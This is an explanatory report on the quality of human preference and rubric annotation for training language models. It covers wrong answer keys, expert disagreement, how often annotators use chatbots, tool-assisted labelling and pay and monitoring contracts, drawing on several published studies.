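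Collecting problems that models fail also collects problems with wrong answer keys, because a wrong key causes correct attempts to be marked as failures and makes a faulty problem look like a hard one. Suppose 5% of submitted problems have a wrong key and the model solves 90% of the sound ones. It then fails 14.5% of all problems, made up of the 5% with wrong keys and 9.5% that are sound but hard. If the vendor keeps only the failures, about a third of the problems it delivers have wrong keys. In this example, a second expert who solves each problem without seeing the key would be more useful than another problem writer.

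### Writing rubrics

Most professional work has no test suite, so experts write rubrics instead. A language model then checks an answer against each criterion, and the score becomes the reward. In Mehta and colleagues' method, the reward is mainly the share of required criteria that the answer meets, adjusted for bonus and penalty criteria. An answer that meets 28 of 30 required criteria gets 0.93 and one that meets 15 gets 0.5, whereas pass-or-fail grading would fail both.

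Surge's rubric writers start by reading several models' answers and restating what the user wants. In one example, a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising a Spanish article on economics. A rubric based only on the literal request would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary. The writers also test each criterion on the model that will do the grading. They grade an answer by hand and check that the model gives the same verdict, then edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes and check that the model's verdict changes too. One criterion, which required a poem to avoid alliteration, failed this test because the model counted the words "his heart" as a violation. A second expert reviews the finished rubric, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements.

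Mehta and colleagues trained a small model (4 billion parameters) on 1,000 prompts with rubrics of this kind. The share of criteria it met on held-out prompts rose by 15.5 percentage points, and its scores on two outside benchmarks rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points. Surge sells this kind of work, so the finding needs independent confirmation. The gains are measured against the same model before training, so they show that the rubrics work as a reward, but not that experts had to write them.

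A language model may be able to write much of the rubric if an expert supplies a good answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), strong language models wrote the criteria for questions in medicine and science, using reference answers in place of expert supervision. Rubrics written with a reference answer were more accurate than those written without one, and a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each question. Expert knowledge still matters, but experts may contribute more by writing reference answers than by writing rubrics.

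Training can also go wrong with a sound rubric if the grader is unreliable. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run on expert-written criteria in which the average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data and then declined. On the validation prompts, the number of answers with full marks rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, and answers became a third shorter, which suggests that the model wasn't simply adding text to raise its score.

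*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) proposes that, before training, developers check that a rubric's scores rank sample answers in the order experts prefer, and use it as a reward only if they do. Language models from other families then judge the trained model's answers without the rubric, to catch score increases that don't reflect better answers.

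Comparing answers directly can be a better use of an expert's time than scoring them with a rubric. For *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks, scoring some tasks with an existing expert-written rubric and comparing answers directly on others. The researchers had instructed a model to write the answers at three levels of quality. The lawyers' comparisons favoured the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time, and their rubric scores did so only 54.2% of the time. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes and a rubric score 4.7 minutes.

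Length explains a good part of this result, because the better answers were usually longer. The researchers had lawyers judge another 300 pairs after reversing which answer was longer, and estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for better answers is associated with length. If that share applies to all the comparisons, lawyers would prefer the better answer only about 56% of the time without the effect of length, which is hardly better than the rubrics. Length swayed these lawyers despite their median of ten years' experience, though this need not all be bias, because a thorough legal answer may need to be longer.

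### Attention, fit and taste

Experts often don't check things they could verify. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), researchers watched domain experts test a system that answers scholarly questions. Only one in ten checked the citations without prompting, even though the study was about errors. Others came across incorrect citations by chance. An annotator with a time limit has even less reason to look up a reference. The lawyers' median of under two minutes also seems short for comparing two pieces of legal work, though they compared the same three answers in turn and had often read them already.

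A degree covers only a small part of the subject it names. A physicist who works on lasers may know little more about cosmology than an interested layperson, yet a project that asks for "physicists" could send her questions on both. Multimodal RewardBench recruited by subject, but even a college subject is broad. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) had experts sort questions by whether they were within, near or outside their expertise, and then judge answers to suitable ones. In another part of the study, experts judged answers to questions they had written themselves, so they knew what a good answer required. This is a sensible way to discourage judging by appearance, but it is slow. The sorted part covered only 20 questions, all in computer science.

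Even well-matched experts disagree. Jha found that MultiPref's two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of all pairs, including pairs where one expert chose a winner and the other called a tie. HelpSteer3's degree requirements brought no visible gain in agreement. Two good programmers can reasonably differ over whether a short function is elegant or hard to maintain, and tests can't settle that. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement among experts on subjective questions as something to study rather than remove from the data. A developer that wants one house style has to choose it, because hiring more senior programmers won't settle which style to use.

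Experts also disagree most on the cases where a buyer would most like a clear verdict. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared subject experts, other coders, crowd workers and language models on classifying texts by set rules. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where different language models gave similar labels, but 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed.

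If a vendor saves money by sending experts only the items on which other annotators disagree, the experts may therefore often disagree too. The vendor will also miss pairs on which laypeople agree because the same persuasive error has misled them all. Yang, Tar and colleagues measured the difficulty of the medical abstracts by how far lay labels were from expert ones, and found that it correlated only weakly with disagreement among the lay annotators. They trained a program to predict this difficulty. Models learned more when experts labelled the abstracts it rated hardest than when they labelled a similar number chosen at random. A vendor could do something similar with preference pairs, but it would first need experts to label a random sample, including pairs on which every layperson agreed.

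## How often annotators use language models, and what that changes

If an expert pastes both answers into a chatbot and submits its choice, the label doesn't reflect her knowledge, and the buyer has paid an expert's rate for a label it could have made itself for far less. Annotators on commercial projects describe this as common, but nobody outside the vendors knows how often it happens. The best measurements of chatbot use come from crowd workers who wrote summaries in 2023.

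### Two studies of written summaries

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar per summary to condense abstracts from a medical journal to about 100 words, a tedious task that a chatbot can do easily. Workers had done the same task for a study before ChatGPT existed, so the researchers had 128 summaries that people had certainly written. They generated another 320 by giving ChatGPT the task's instructions, then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. It correctly classified 99% of the summaries they had held back for testing. GPTZero, an off-the-shelf detector, identified only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

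The classifier gives each summary a probability of being machine-written. Of the 46 new summaries, 21 (46%) scored above 50% and 15 (33%) scored above 98%. The headline estimate of 33% to 46% reflects these two cut-offs and leaves out the uncertainty from the small sample. The 95% confidence intervals for the two figures together span 20% to 61%.

The researchers also recorded keystrokes to check the classifier, but did not use them to produce the estimate. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. This is a weak check, because a classifier that wrongly flagged a quarter of human summaries would still label all five correctly 24% of the time. Pasting alone is also weak evidence of model use, since workers pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, often pieces of the abstract. Stronger evidence comes from the 13 pasted summaries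 that shared little text with the abstract. The classifier flagged ten of them, even at the stricter cut-off.

In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro repeated the task with 161 workers on Prolific and estimated that about 35% of the summaries were machine-written. Three ways of turning the classifier's output into a rate gave 33.3%, 35.2% and 35.4%, and the widest interval ran from 27.8% to 43.0%. The article came out in 2025, but the workers wrote these summaries four to six weeks after the Mechanical Turk study, so both rates describe the summer of 2023.

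The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries that involved pasting and 9% of those that did not. Some of the 9% may have come from workers who retyped a chatbot's text. If they were all false alarms, and the classifier had the same false-alarm rate on pasted text and missed no chatbot text, the true rate of chatbot use would be about 27% instead of 33%. That would still be more than a quarter of workers, on a task the original study used to see how people summarise.

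### Asking workers not to use a chatbot

In a second experiment, Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro divided 720 Prolific workers into nine groups, one for each combination of three instructions and three page designs. Workers were given no request, asked to use their own words, or asked directly not to use a language model. The page was ordinary, showed the abstract as an image, or disabled copy and paste. Estimated language model use was 27.6% with no restriction and 15.9% when workers were asked directly not to use a model and saw the abstract as an image, a fall of 42%.

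Each group had only about 80 people, so comparisons between two groups are imprecise. In the more reliable analysis of all 720 people, the direct request, the image and the block on pasting each reduced language model use. Asking people to write "in your own words" made almost no difference.

These measures have drawbacks. A page that blocks pasting also stops the researcher from seeing who pastes, and a direct request gives people a reason to deny what they did. Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro asked workers in a questionnaire afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT. Of the 31 workers who had left clear traces, such as an impossibly fast time or stray text from the ChatGPT page, only 11 admitted it. Workers who received the direct request also kept fewer of the abstract's key terms in their summaries. The researchers suspect that these workers became wary of reusing the abstract's phrases,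 although nobody had told them not to.

Speed is a less dependable sign of language model use than it seems. Workers who admitted using a model took 21.9% less time overall, but the difference was not statistically significant in the groups that were given the text as an image or blocked from pasting. Those obstacles are probably much less effective now than in 2023, because chatbots can read images and some tools work on any text the user selects.

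*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers who run such studies, conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed machine-written ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies. These shares don't measure how often workers use language models. A researcher who collects 100 answers, each with a 1% chance of being machine-written, has a 63% chance of receiving at least one, while a researcher who never checks will report none.

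Most of the 44 had judged by writing style or unusually fast work. Only five had used automated detectors, and six had left suspect answers in their data without marking them. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a 2025 result that 34% of Prolific participants report using language models for open-ended questions. That is close to the 2023 estimates, but the true figure could be much higher if people who use a model often deny it.

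### Accounts from commercial projects

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) gives the most direct evidence about commercial work. This report for the technology news site 404 Media draws on internal documents and accounts from three contractors on OpenAI projects. Some OpenAI contractors rate and critique ChatGPT's responses to real users, which is close to preference annotation. Two of the three said that people had lost their work for using AI. One said this happened "all the time", with "tons" caught in a group of thousands. According to one document, the projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. "Tons" might mean 1% of them or 20%, and it covers only those whom reviewers caught.

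The instructions forbid reviewers to use GPTZero or any other AI-detection tool, on the grounds that they are unreliable. Scale AI's supervisors had received the opposite advice for dealing with machine-written spam on Bulba. The instructions also bar reviewers from using AI themselves, including Grammarly and machine translation. Reviewers must judge the overall pattern of someone's work, looking for signs such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. They must not reveal why they suspect AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

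A simple calculation supports the newer advice. Suppose that one submission in ten is machine-written, and that a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 submissions, it flags 80 machine-written ones and 45 human ones, so more than a third of the flagged submissions are human-written. However, a reviewer who counts em dashes may do no better. An annotator who isn't told why they are suspected also cannot easily contest the suspicion.

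Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor. A spokesperson told him that Mercor's contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that the company immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. The statement does not include the number of removals or the criteria for confirmation. One contractor who admitted using AI after needing "a little boost" shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

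HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays interviews with other workers, published by New Scientist in June 2026. One worker, under the pseudonym Alice, said that using chatbots for the work was very widespread, though every company she had worked for had clear rules against it. She tells the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of machine writing and thinks only careless people get caught. She feels no guilt, and blames starvation wages and projects that end without warning.

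Bob, who worked for Outlier, used AI against the rules and then got promoted to a job that included catching others who did. A monitoring tool took screenshots at random moments. Some showed a chatbot in another tab, and the names of folders on people's desktops also gave them away. He said management's attitude ranged from mild tolerance to outright prohibition. Carol first had a model check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income. Putting everything through a model then became easier, and she now uses one to write scenarios and another to produce the accompanying files.

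Carol's account suggests that strict review can encourage chatbot use as well as deter it. If one badly rated task can end a contract, it is sensible for an annotator to have a model check the task against a long rubric. Alice's account suggests caution in interpreting removals, because a vendor that removes fewer people this year may have less machine-made work, or its annotators may have learned to hide it. Screenshots also can't show a chatbot used on a phone.

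A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. They doubted that it mattered much, because hundreds of other people were rating too. Those people can outvote a bad label if many of them rate each pair, but in the standard set-up each pair gets only one label, which may be this contractor's. A deliberately wrong label also does about twice the damage of a random one, because it cancels a careful annotator's label on a similar pair.

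### Why the summary rates may not apply

There seems to be no published estimate of how often commercial annotators let a model choose between two answers. The 2023 rates are for written text from workers on open platforms who earned about $15 or £9 an hour, so it would be a mistake to apply the 35% figure to a commercial dataset.

The rate for preference labels could well be lower. An annotator who wants to save effort can pick an answer without reading, which is faster than copying a prompt and two long answers into a chatbot. Expert platforms also pay more, and some monitor annotators' screens. But using a model saves more time on a pair that takes 20 minutes to read carefully than it did on a 100-word summary. Models are also much better than they were in 2023, so annotators have more reason to trust them with legal or mathematical questions. And because a rating has no writing style,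 neither a reviewer nor a classifier can tell from a single label whether a person or a model chose it.

Written explanations would be easier to test for language model use, since a vendor could train a classifier on them much as Veselovsky and colleagues did. But the result would be hard to interpret, because an annotator may make her own choice and ask a chatbot to phrase her reason in better English, or copy the chatbot's choice and type a few words of her own.

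A vendor could estimate the rate from the labels alone if it had pairs on which people and chatbots usually disagree. Let h be the share of supervised annotators who choose the chatbots' favourite, g the share of chatbots' own answers that favour it, and x the share of ordinary annotators who choose it. The share of ordinary annotators who are copying a chatbot is then

m = (x − h) / (g − h)

Suppose people and a language model tend to choose differently on certain pairs of responses. If annotators supervised to prevent model use choose one kind of response 30% of the time, the model chooses it 90% of the time, and ordinary annotators choose it 42% of the time, then an estimated 20% of the ordinary annotators' choices come from the model, because 42% is a fifth of the way from 30% to 90%. This works only if ordinary annotators would otherwise choose as the supervised ones do, and such pairs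 get harder to find as developers train models to match people's choices. The method estimates an overall rate without identifying anyone, which may make it fairer than treating em dashes as a sign that an annotator used a model.

### What a borrowed choice does to the data

Unlike a random click, a chatbot's choice reflects the chatbot's preference between the two answers. For the sleep pair, suppose, for illustration, that 35 of the 100 annotators stop judging for themselves and that 70% of the remaining 65 still favour the long plan.

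| What the 35 annotators do | Average votes for the plan | Score gap that best fits the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully, like the rest | 70 | 0.85 |
| Click at random | 63 | 0.53 |
| Copy a chatbot that prefers the plan | 80.5 | 1.42 |
| Copy a chatbot that prefers the sentence | 45.5 | −0.18 |

Random clicks only shrink the gap, but copying a chatbot's choices can widen the majority's lead or reverse it, depending on which answer the chatbot picks. Language-model judges tend to rate long answers higher, so the plan would probably gain votes. Votes for the single sentence would fall from 30 to about 20, even though no annotator's preference had changed.

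Random clicking lowers agreement statistics, while copying the same chatbot can raise them. The two annotators in the earlier example agree on 70% of pairs and have a kappa of 0.4. If each has a 35% chance of clicking at random on any pair, agreement falls to about 58% and kappa to 0.17. If each instead has a 35% chance of copying the same chatbot, and the chatbot agrees with people as often as they agree with one another, agreement rises to about 74% and kappa to 0.47. Removing people for low agreement would therefore miss the copiers. Peer prediction, which pays people according to how their answers relate to those of others, is one proposed way to detect them.

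Real annotators use different chatbots and sometimes overrule them, so their labels would not match perfectly, but different models still tend to make similar choices. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes an experiment on labelling themes in conversations, which compared labels from GPT-4 and Meta's Llama with each other and with those of unassisted people. The measure was F1, which is 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly and 0 when they have nothing in common. The two models scored 0.62 against each other, and 0.47 and 0.44 against the people.

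The summaries on Prolific show a similar pattern in writing. The summaries that the classifier flagged scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity between texts, and the others scored 27.1%. The classifier itself may account for some of this difference, because a classifier that recognises ChatGPT's typical features tends to select texts that resemble one another. The flagged summaries also kept more of the abstract's key terms (40.1% against 31.2%), which the researchers treat as a sign of quality. A reviewer who read the flagged summaries one at a time would have had little reason to reject them, and would have missed the loss of variety, which is visible only across the whole set.

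### When annotators see a model's suggestion

Schroeder and colleagues tested a milder case than copying a chatbot outright, in which annotators see a model's suggestion and can reject it. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and plan in advance, and recruited 410 annotators on Prolific, who made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, annotators read excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination and marked which of 20 themes applied.

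One group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's labels as a list of suggested tags, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as highlighted options already in the form. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. A majority chose 40% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them, depending on how the suggestions appeared. The share on which all five people agreed with GPT-4 rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%. Llama's suggestions had a smaller but still large effect, and a majority accepted 65% of them.

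Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI evidently did not make them much more cautious. Annotators who saw suggestions said they understood the task better, and in the New York experiments they were also more confident in their answers. Annotators got about 12% of the comprehension questions wrong, and suggestions did not change this significantly. People were still reading the excerpts, so such checks would not have revealed the change in the labels.

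GPT-4's suggestions did not save time, although Schroeder and colleagues had expected them to. People spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them. However, the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions' quality, which could account for the difference. A worker who is paid a fixed sum per task and can accept suggestions without rating them may well go faster.

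Nobody had an independent answer key, so the shift does not prove that the labels got worse. When choosing among 20 themes, a person can easily overlook one that applies, and a suggestion may be a useful reminder. But some changes are hard to explain as reminders alone. The number of excerpts that the crowd labeled as showing people basing their vaccine decisions on data rose from four without suggestions to 19 with GPT-4's list. A health department using the assisted labels would draw quite a different conclusion about what persuades people.

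The effect could differ in size for preference data. A preference pair has only two options, so annotators have no long list of labels to overlook, although a chatbot can still point out an error they missed. Trained experts may also resist bad suggestions better than crowd workers do. The experiment does show that human reviewers can leave most of a model's choices in place. It also shows that testing a model against labels made with its suggestions can raise its score. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

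### The case for a ban

Model collapse, the deterioration of models trained on machine-written text, is the weakest reason for banning chatbots from preference labelling, though much of the press coverage uses it to justify a ban. HuffPost Greece quotes Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham as calling collapse the worst case and saying it probably doesn't happen in practice, since even 10% human data offsets it. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* notes that Cox's report does not prove collapse in OpenAI's systems. Preference labels also add no text to the training data, so the concern applies more to machine-written answers and rubrics, which do.

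A better argument for a ban is that a developer can collect a model's opinions itself, and do it more carefully. It can choose the model, show it each pair in both orders to remove a preference for the first answer, ask several times and combine the results with those of other models. An annotator with one chatbot window is unlikely to do any of this, and the developer doesn't learn which model she used or on which pairs. Human labels are also the natural check on automated judges. If some of those labels secretly come from similar models, the judges will seem more accurate than they are, much as GPT-4 did in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

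How much model use matters also depends on what annotators are asked to provide. A chatbot's answer is not evidence of a community's views, even if it usually matches the majority. On a factual question, where the answer came from matters much less than whether someone has checked it. Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro therefore warn against equating model use with cheating, and point out that even a spellchecker makes the distinction less clear.

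### The case for open use

Bans are also hard to enforce. Even the strictest combination of measures on Prolific left more than half of the estimated use, and a ban with weak detection mostly removes the annotators who hide their use badly. A rule that covers translation tools can also exclude people who judge well but write poor English. If annotators could use a model openly, the developer would at least know which labels it had influenced.

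The most detailed public example of open use of language models comes from Skywork AI, which trains reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company collected 40 million existing preference pairs from public sources and selected 26 million of them, with people and language models doing different parts of the checking.

Skywork's annotators saw the conversation, both answers and a language model's notes on the pair. The notes covered the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want from an answer, and how to judge the pair. Annotators corrected these notes and could use search engines and chatbots, including models that specialise in mathematics or code. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a model run any code whose correctness was in question. The rules strictly prohibited relying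 on a model for the whole label, and annotators made the final judgement.

The company kept these "gold" labels apart from "silver" labels, which language models produced. It trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones and looked for more pairs like those it got wrong. If the reward model gave the human choice a probability p, the number of similar pairs it fetched was

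k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = ⌈8(1 − p)⌉ otherwise,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A pair that the reward model got wrong brought in eight new ones, a pair with p = 0.6 brought in four, and a pair with p = 0.9 only one. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar gold examples in the prompt and the two answers in random order. After eight rounds Skywork had about a million pairs, and it selected the rest automatically, using reward models and language models without further human labelling.

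Liu and colleagues tested parts of this method in the first round by measuring the resulting reward model's average score on a set of benchmarks. Filtering the data with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. They then compared three ways for the same people to label, starting from a score of 71.0.

| What annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
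|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The model's notes as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and chatbots | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each group of labels came from a different subset of the data, and reward models trained on those subsets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 points is therefore too small to distinguish from no gain, but the gain of 3.2 is much too large to be explained by differences between the subsets. People with tools did far better than people without them, and far better than the language models did alone in the separate test.

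It is less clear that chatbots caused the improvement. The full procedure added search engines, chatbots and compulsory checks together, and annotators who have to look things up presumably also spend longer on each pair. A version that allowed search engines but not chatbots, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3-Preference, would separate their effects, but Liu and colleagues did not report one. Several of the benchmarks also test whether an answer is correct, where looking things up helps most. The result is weak evidence about matters of taste, where a chatbot has nothing to look up and can only contribute its own preference.

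Skywork's finished reward model, which has 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison averaged 73.8 with 70 billion parameters. The improvement comes from the whole pipeline and its 26 million pairs, so it does not measure how much chatbots add to an annotator's judgement.

A vendor could measure how a chatbot's opinion changes annotators' choices by having them record a choice before they see it and again afterwards. The chatbot would be worth using if annotators mostly changed their minds about errors that someone else could verify. If they also changed their minds about which answer had the better tone, it would be better to keep their first choice.

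## How pay and monitoring shape effort

Comparing two long answers properly is tiring, and the annotator alone bears that burden. A label looks the same whether it took twenty minutes or twenty seconds, though the vendor can get some idea of the work involved from reviews, test items and screen recordings. The developer receives only the labels and usually knows even less. Economists call this moral hazard, where one party decides how hard to work and another pays for the result without being able to see that decision.

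Hiring more skilled annotators doesn't ensure that they read carefully. A physician's expertise doesn't improve her ratings of answers she only skims, even if she would have spotted a wrong dosage by reading both.

### What each form of pay rewards

Suppose a pair of responses takes 15 minutes to judge carefully and 3 minutes to skim. At $5 per task, a careful annotator earns $20 an hour and a skimmer earns $100. Hourly pay removes this reward for rushing, but an annotator can earn the same by working slowly or not at all, so the vendor has to check that the logged hours are real. If the vendor also sets a time limit and pays nothing for tasks that run over, as on Victoria's project, hourly pay works much like pay per task.

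| Arrangement | What raises the annotator's income | What goes unrewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Logged time | Care within the hour |
| Pay per task | Finished tasks | Extra time on a hard pair |
| Bonus for passing a check | Whatever the check measures | Care that the check can't detect, or that goes beyond the pass mark |
| Removal after a failed check | Staying just good enough to keep the account | Anything better than that |

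How well the threat of removal deters skimming depends on what an annotator has to lose. If skimming brings in an extra $200 a week and the vendor has a 10% chance of catching it each week, the expected loss exceeds the gain only if losing the account costs the annotator more than $2,000. Someone who expects a year of steady work has that much to lose, but someone whose project may end on Friday probably doesn't. Vendors that cancel projects without warning therefore weaken one of their main controls on effort.

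The vendor's incentives create a similar problem. Suppose it sells each label for $10, pays the annotator $5 and could spend $1 on a review. Without the review, it keeps $5 per label. If it reviews every label and rejects one in ten, it has to buy and review 1.11 labels for each one it delivers, and it keeps $3.33. The review pays for itself only if the developer would otherwise notice the bad labels and order less. Weekly delivery deadlines also discourage review. The published models of annotators' effort discussed here include only a company and an annotator, so they don't cover the vendor's incentives.

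### Experiments on pay

Most of the experimental evidence comes from simple tasks with right answers. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) describes a Mechanical Turk experiment in which workers had to spot differences. Workers with a higher base payment gave significantly more correct answers than those with a lower one (p = 0.030), and so did workers who received an unexpected bonus on top of the low payment (p = 0.047). The researchers suspect that higher pay increases effort because workers lose more if the buyer rejects their work and pays nothing. If so, even a flat payment partly rewards quality. The same could apply to vendors that pay only for accepted tasks, provided annotators believe that reviewers can recognise careful work.

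A bonus can also be an expensive way to improve accuracy. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), 307 people labelled images for a base payment of £4.50, and some could earn another £3 for accuracy. The bonus raised accuracy by 3% but slowed the work. Clear rules in the instructions raised accuracy at a lower labour cost. Similarly, Meta's $250-an-hour experts agreed much more often after its team explained what counted as a major error.

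Workers seem to favour bonuses. In a survey of Mechanical Turk workers reported in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), 73.0% said that bonuses increase their effort, and 49.3% said that higher pay does. Some doubted that buyers would pay the bonus. One warned that very high rates cause rushing, because workers try to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them. Vendors that release a limited batch of well-paid tasks to a large pool of annotators create the same incentive to rush. The survey recorded workers' opinions about their own effort and didn't measure whether their work improved.

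There seems to be no published experiment in which a vendor randomly varied pay and measured the quality of preference labels. Such an experiment is difficult partly because paying a bonus for accuracy requires measuring it, and most preference pairs have no answer key.

### Checking with experts and with repeats

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, whose model treats each choice as either careful or random, Liu and colleagues measure effort by η, the probability that a choice is careful. If a share p of the population prefers answer A, the annotator picks A with probability

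½ + η(p − ½)

The company wants to learn η from a limited number of checks. One way is to have an expert label a random sample of the annotator's pairs and count how often the two agree. The other, which Liu and colleagues call self-consistency monitoring, is to show the annotator some pairs twice and count how often she makes the same choice. In both cases the chance of passing one check is

(1 + cη) / 2

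and the methods differ only in c, which measures how well a check separates care from coin-flipping. For the expert check, c is the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½), where p_e is the chance that the expert picks A. For the repeat check, c is 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that even a careful annotator has to guess the second time.

The sleep pair shows why expert checks are weak. If the expert is a random member of the same population, both p and p_e are 0.7 and c is 0.16. A perfectly careful annotator then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who flips a coin on every pair.

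Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the errors of any test. Here, it gives the minimum number of checks needed to distinguish an annotator who is always careful from one who is careful on 80% of pairs, if the chances of mistaking each for the other must add up to no more than 10%.

| Check | c | Always careful: passes | Careful on 80% of pairs: passes | Fewest checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
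| Expert, on pairs that split people 70–30 | 0.16 | 58% | 56.4% | About 3,100 |
| Expert, on pairs that split people 90–10 | 0.64 | 82% | 75.6% | About 130 |
| Repeat, δ = 0.02 | 0.98 | 99% | 89.2% | 10 |
| Repeat, δ = 0.64 | 0.36 | 68% | 64.4% | About 550 |

The researchers consider an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week. Even an idealised expert who knew exactly how people split on each pair would need 100 to 500 checks on three of the four real datasets they examined, including HelpSteer. A company that could afford to have experts check several hundred of those labels might as well have the experts do the labelling.

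The case for repeats depends heavily on δ. Liu and colleagues use 0.02 in their main simulations of contracts, so a careful annotator makes the same choice 99% of the time. The Prolific participants who judged personalised answers again after three days made the same choice only 68% of the time. If all of them were careful, δ was 0.64, and repeats would be worse than expert checks on clear pairs, though still better on pairs like the sleep pair. Some participants were presumably careless, so the true δ for that task was probably lower. Liu and colleagues find the same general pattern at other values of δ, but a vendor would have to measure δ on its own tasks to interpret a failed repeat.

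Repeated items also fail to catch shortcuts that give the same result twice. An annotator who always picks the longer answer passes every repeat, and so does one who remembers her first choice and repeats it. But an annotator who reads carefully and has no settled opinion can fail about half of them. Ghafouri and colleagues consider this lack of a settled opinion common on questions of value. If pay depends on repeats, annotators gain by consistently following a simple rule.

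### A bonus or a payment for each passed check

Liu and colleagues compare two contracts a company can use to turn the results of n checks into pay. A binary contract pays a fixed bonus if the annotator passes enough of the checks. A linear contract assigns an amount to each check result and pays the average, so each additional pass raises pay by the same amount.

They measure each contract by its shortfall, which is how much worse off the company is than in an ideal case where it can see η directly and pay for exactly the care it wants. The shortfall arises because the checks involve luck. The model assumes that annotators dislike uncertain pay, so the company has to pay them extra to accept the risk of failing despite careful work. As n grows, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

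1 / (In) for linear contracts, and

1 / √(In log n) for binary contracts,

where I is the Fisher information in one check, a standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity. Here it equals c² / (1 − c²η²). At η = 0.9, an expert check on a 70–30 pair has I = 0.026, and a repeat has 4.3 if δ is 0.02 but only 0.14 if δ is 0.64. One repeat is therefore worth about 165 of those expert checks in the first case and between five and six in the second.

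If these formulas already held for small n, going from 20 checks to 80 would cut the linear shortfall to 25% of its size and the binary one to 41%. Liu and colleagues also prove that no other form of contract can shrink the shortfall faster than 1/(In). The formulas describe only how fast the shortfall shrinks, so they don't show which contract is better at a particular n.

A bonus falls short of the ideal because annotators respond to the pass mark. An annotator well above it gains almost nothing from more care, so she relaxes until she has a real chance of failing, and whether she gets the bonus then depends on luck. Earlier theoretical work found that bonuses approach the ideal exponentially fast, but it assumed that workers choose between a few fixed levels of effort, whereas annotators can reduce theirs gradually.

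Suppose a test has 20 golden questions, each with two options, and a pass mark of 18. An annotator answers correctly whenever she is careful and guesses otherwise. If she is careful on 90% of items, she is right 95% of the time, because half of her guesses are correct, and she passes with probability 0.92. If she is careful on 60%, she is right 80% of the time and passes with probability 0.21. The table compares a $20 bonus for passing with a payment of $2 for each correct answer after the tenth.

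| Items judged carefully | Right answers | Chance of passing | Average pay with the bonus | Average pay per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 0.21 | $4.10 | $12 |
| 70% | 85% | 0.40 | $8.10 | $14 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.68 | $13.50 | $16 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.92 | $18.50 | $18 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | $20 | $20 |

Going from 80% to 90% careful is worth about $5 to an annotator with the bonus and $2 with the payment per answer. Going from 90% to 100% is worth $1.50 with the bonus and $2 with the payment per answer. With only 20 questions, the bonus can therefore be the stronger incentive for someone near the pass mark, even though the payment per answer works better in the long run.

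Adding questions doesn't help much if the pass mark stays at 90%. On a 200-question test with a pass mark of 180, an annotator who is careful on only 85% of items passes about 92% of the time. On the short test, she had to be careful on 90% of items to have the same chance. Unless the company raises the pass mark as it adds questions, annotators can take less care without lowering their chance of passing.

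Using the same test to decide whom to remove would be harsh. An annotator who is careful on 90% of items fails about one test in thirteen. If the vendor tested her every week and removed her after one failure, she would have less than an even chance of lasting ten weeks.

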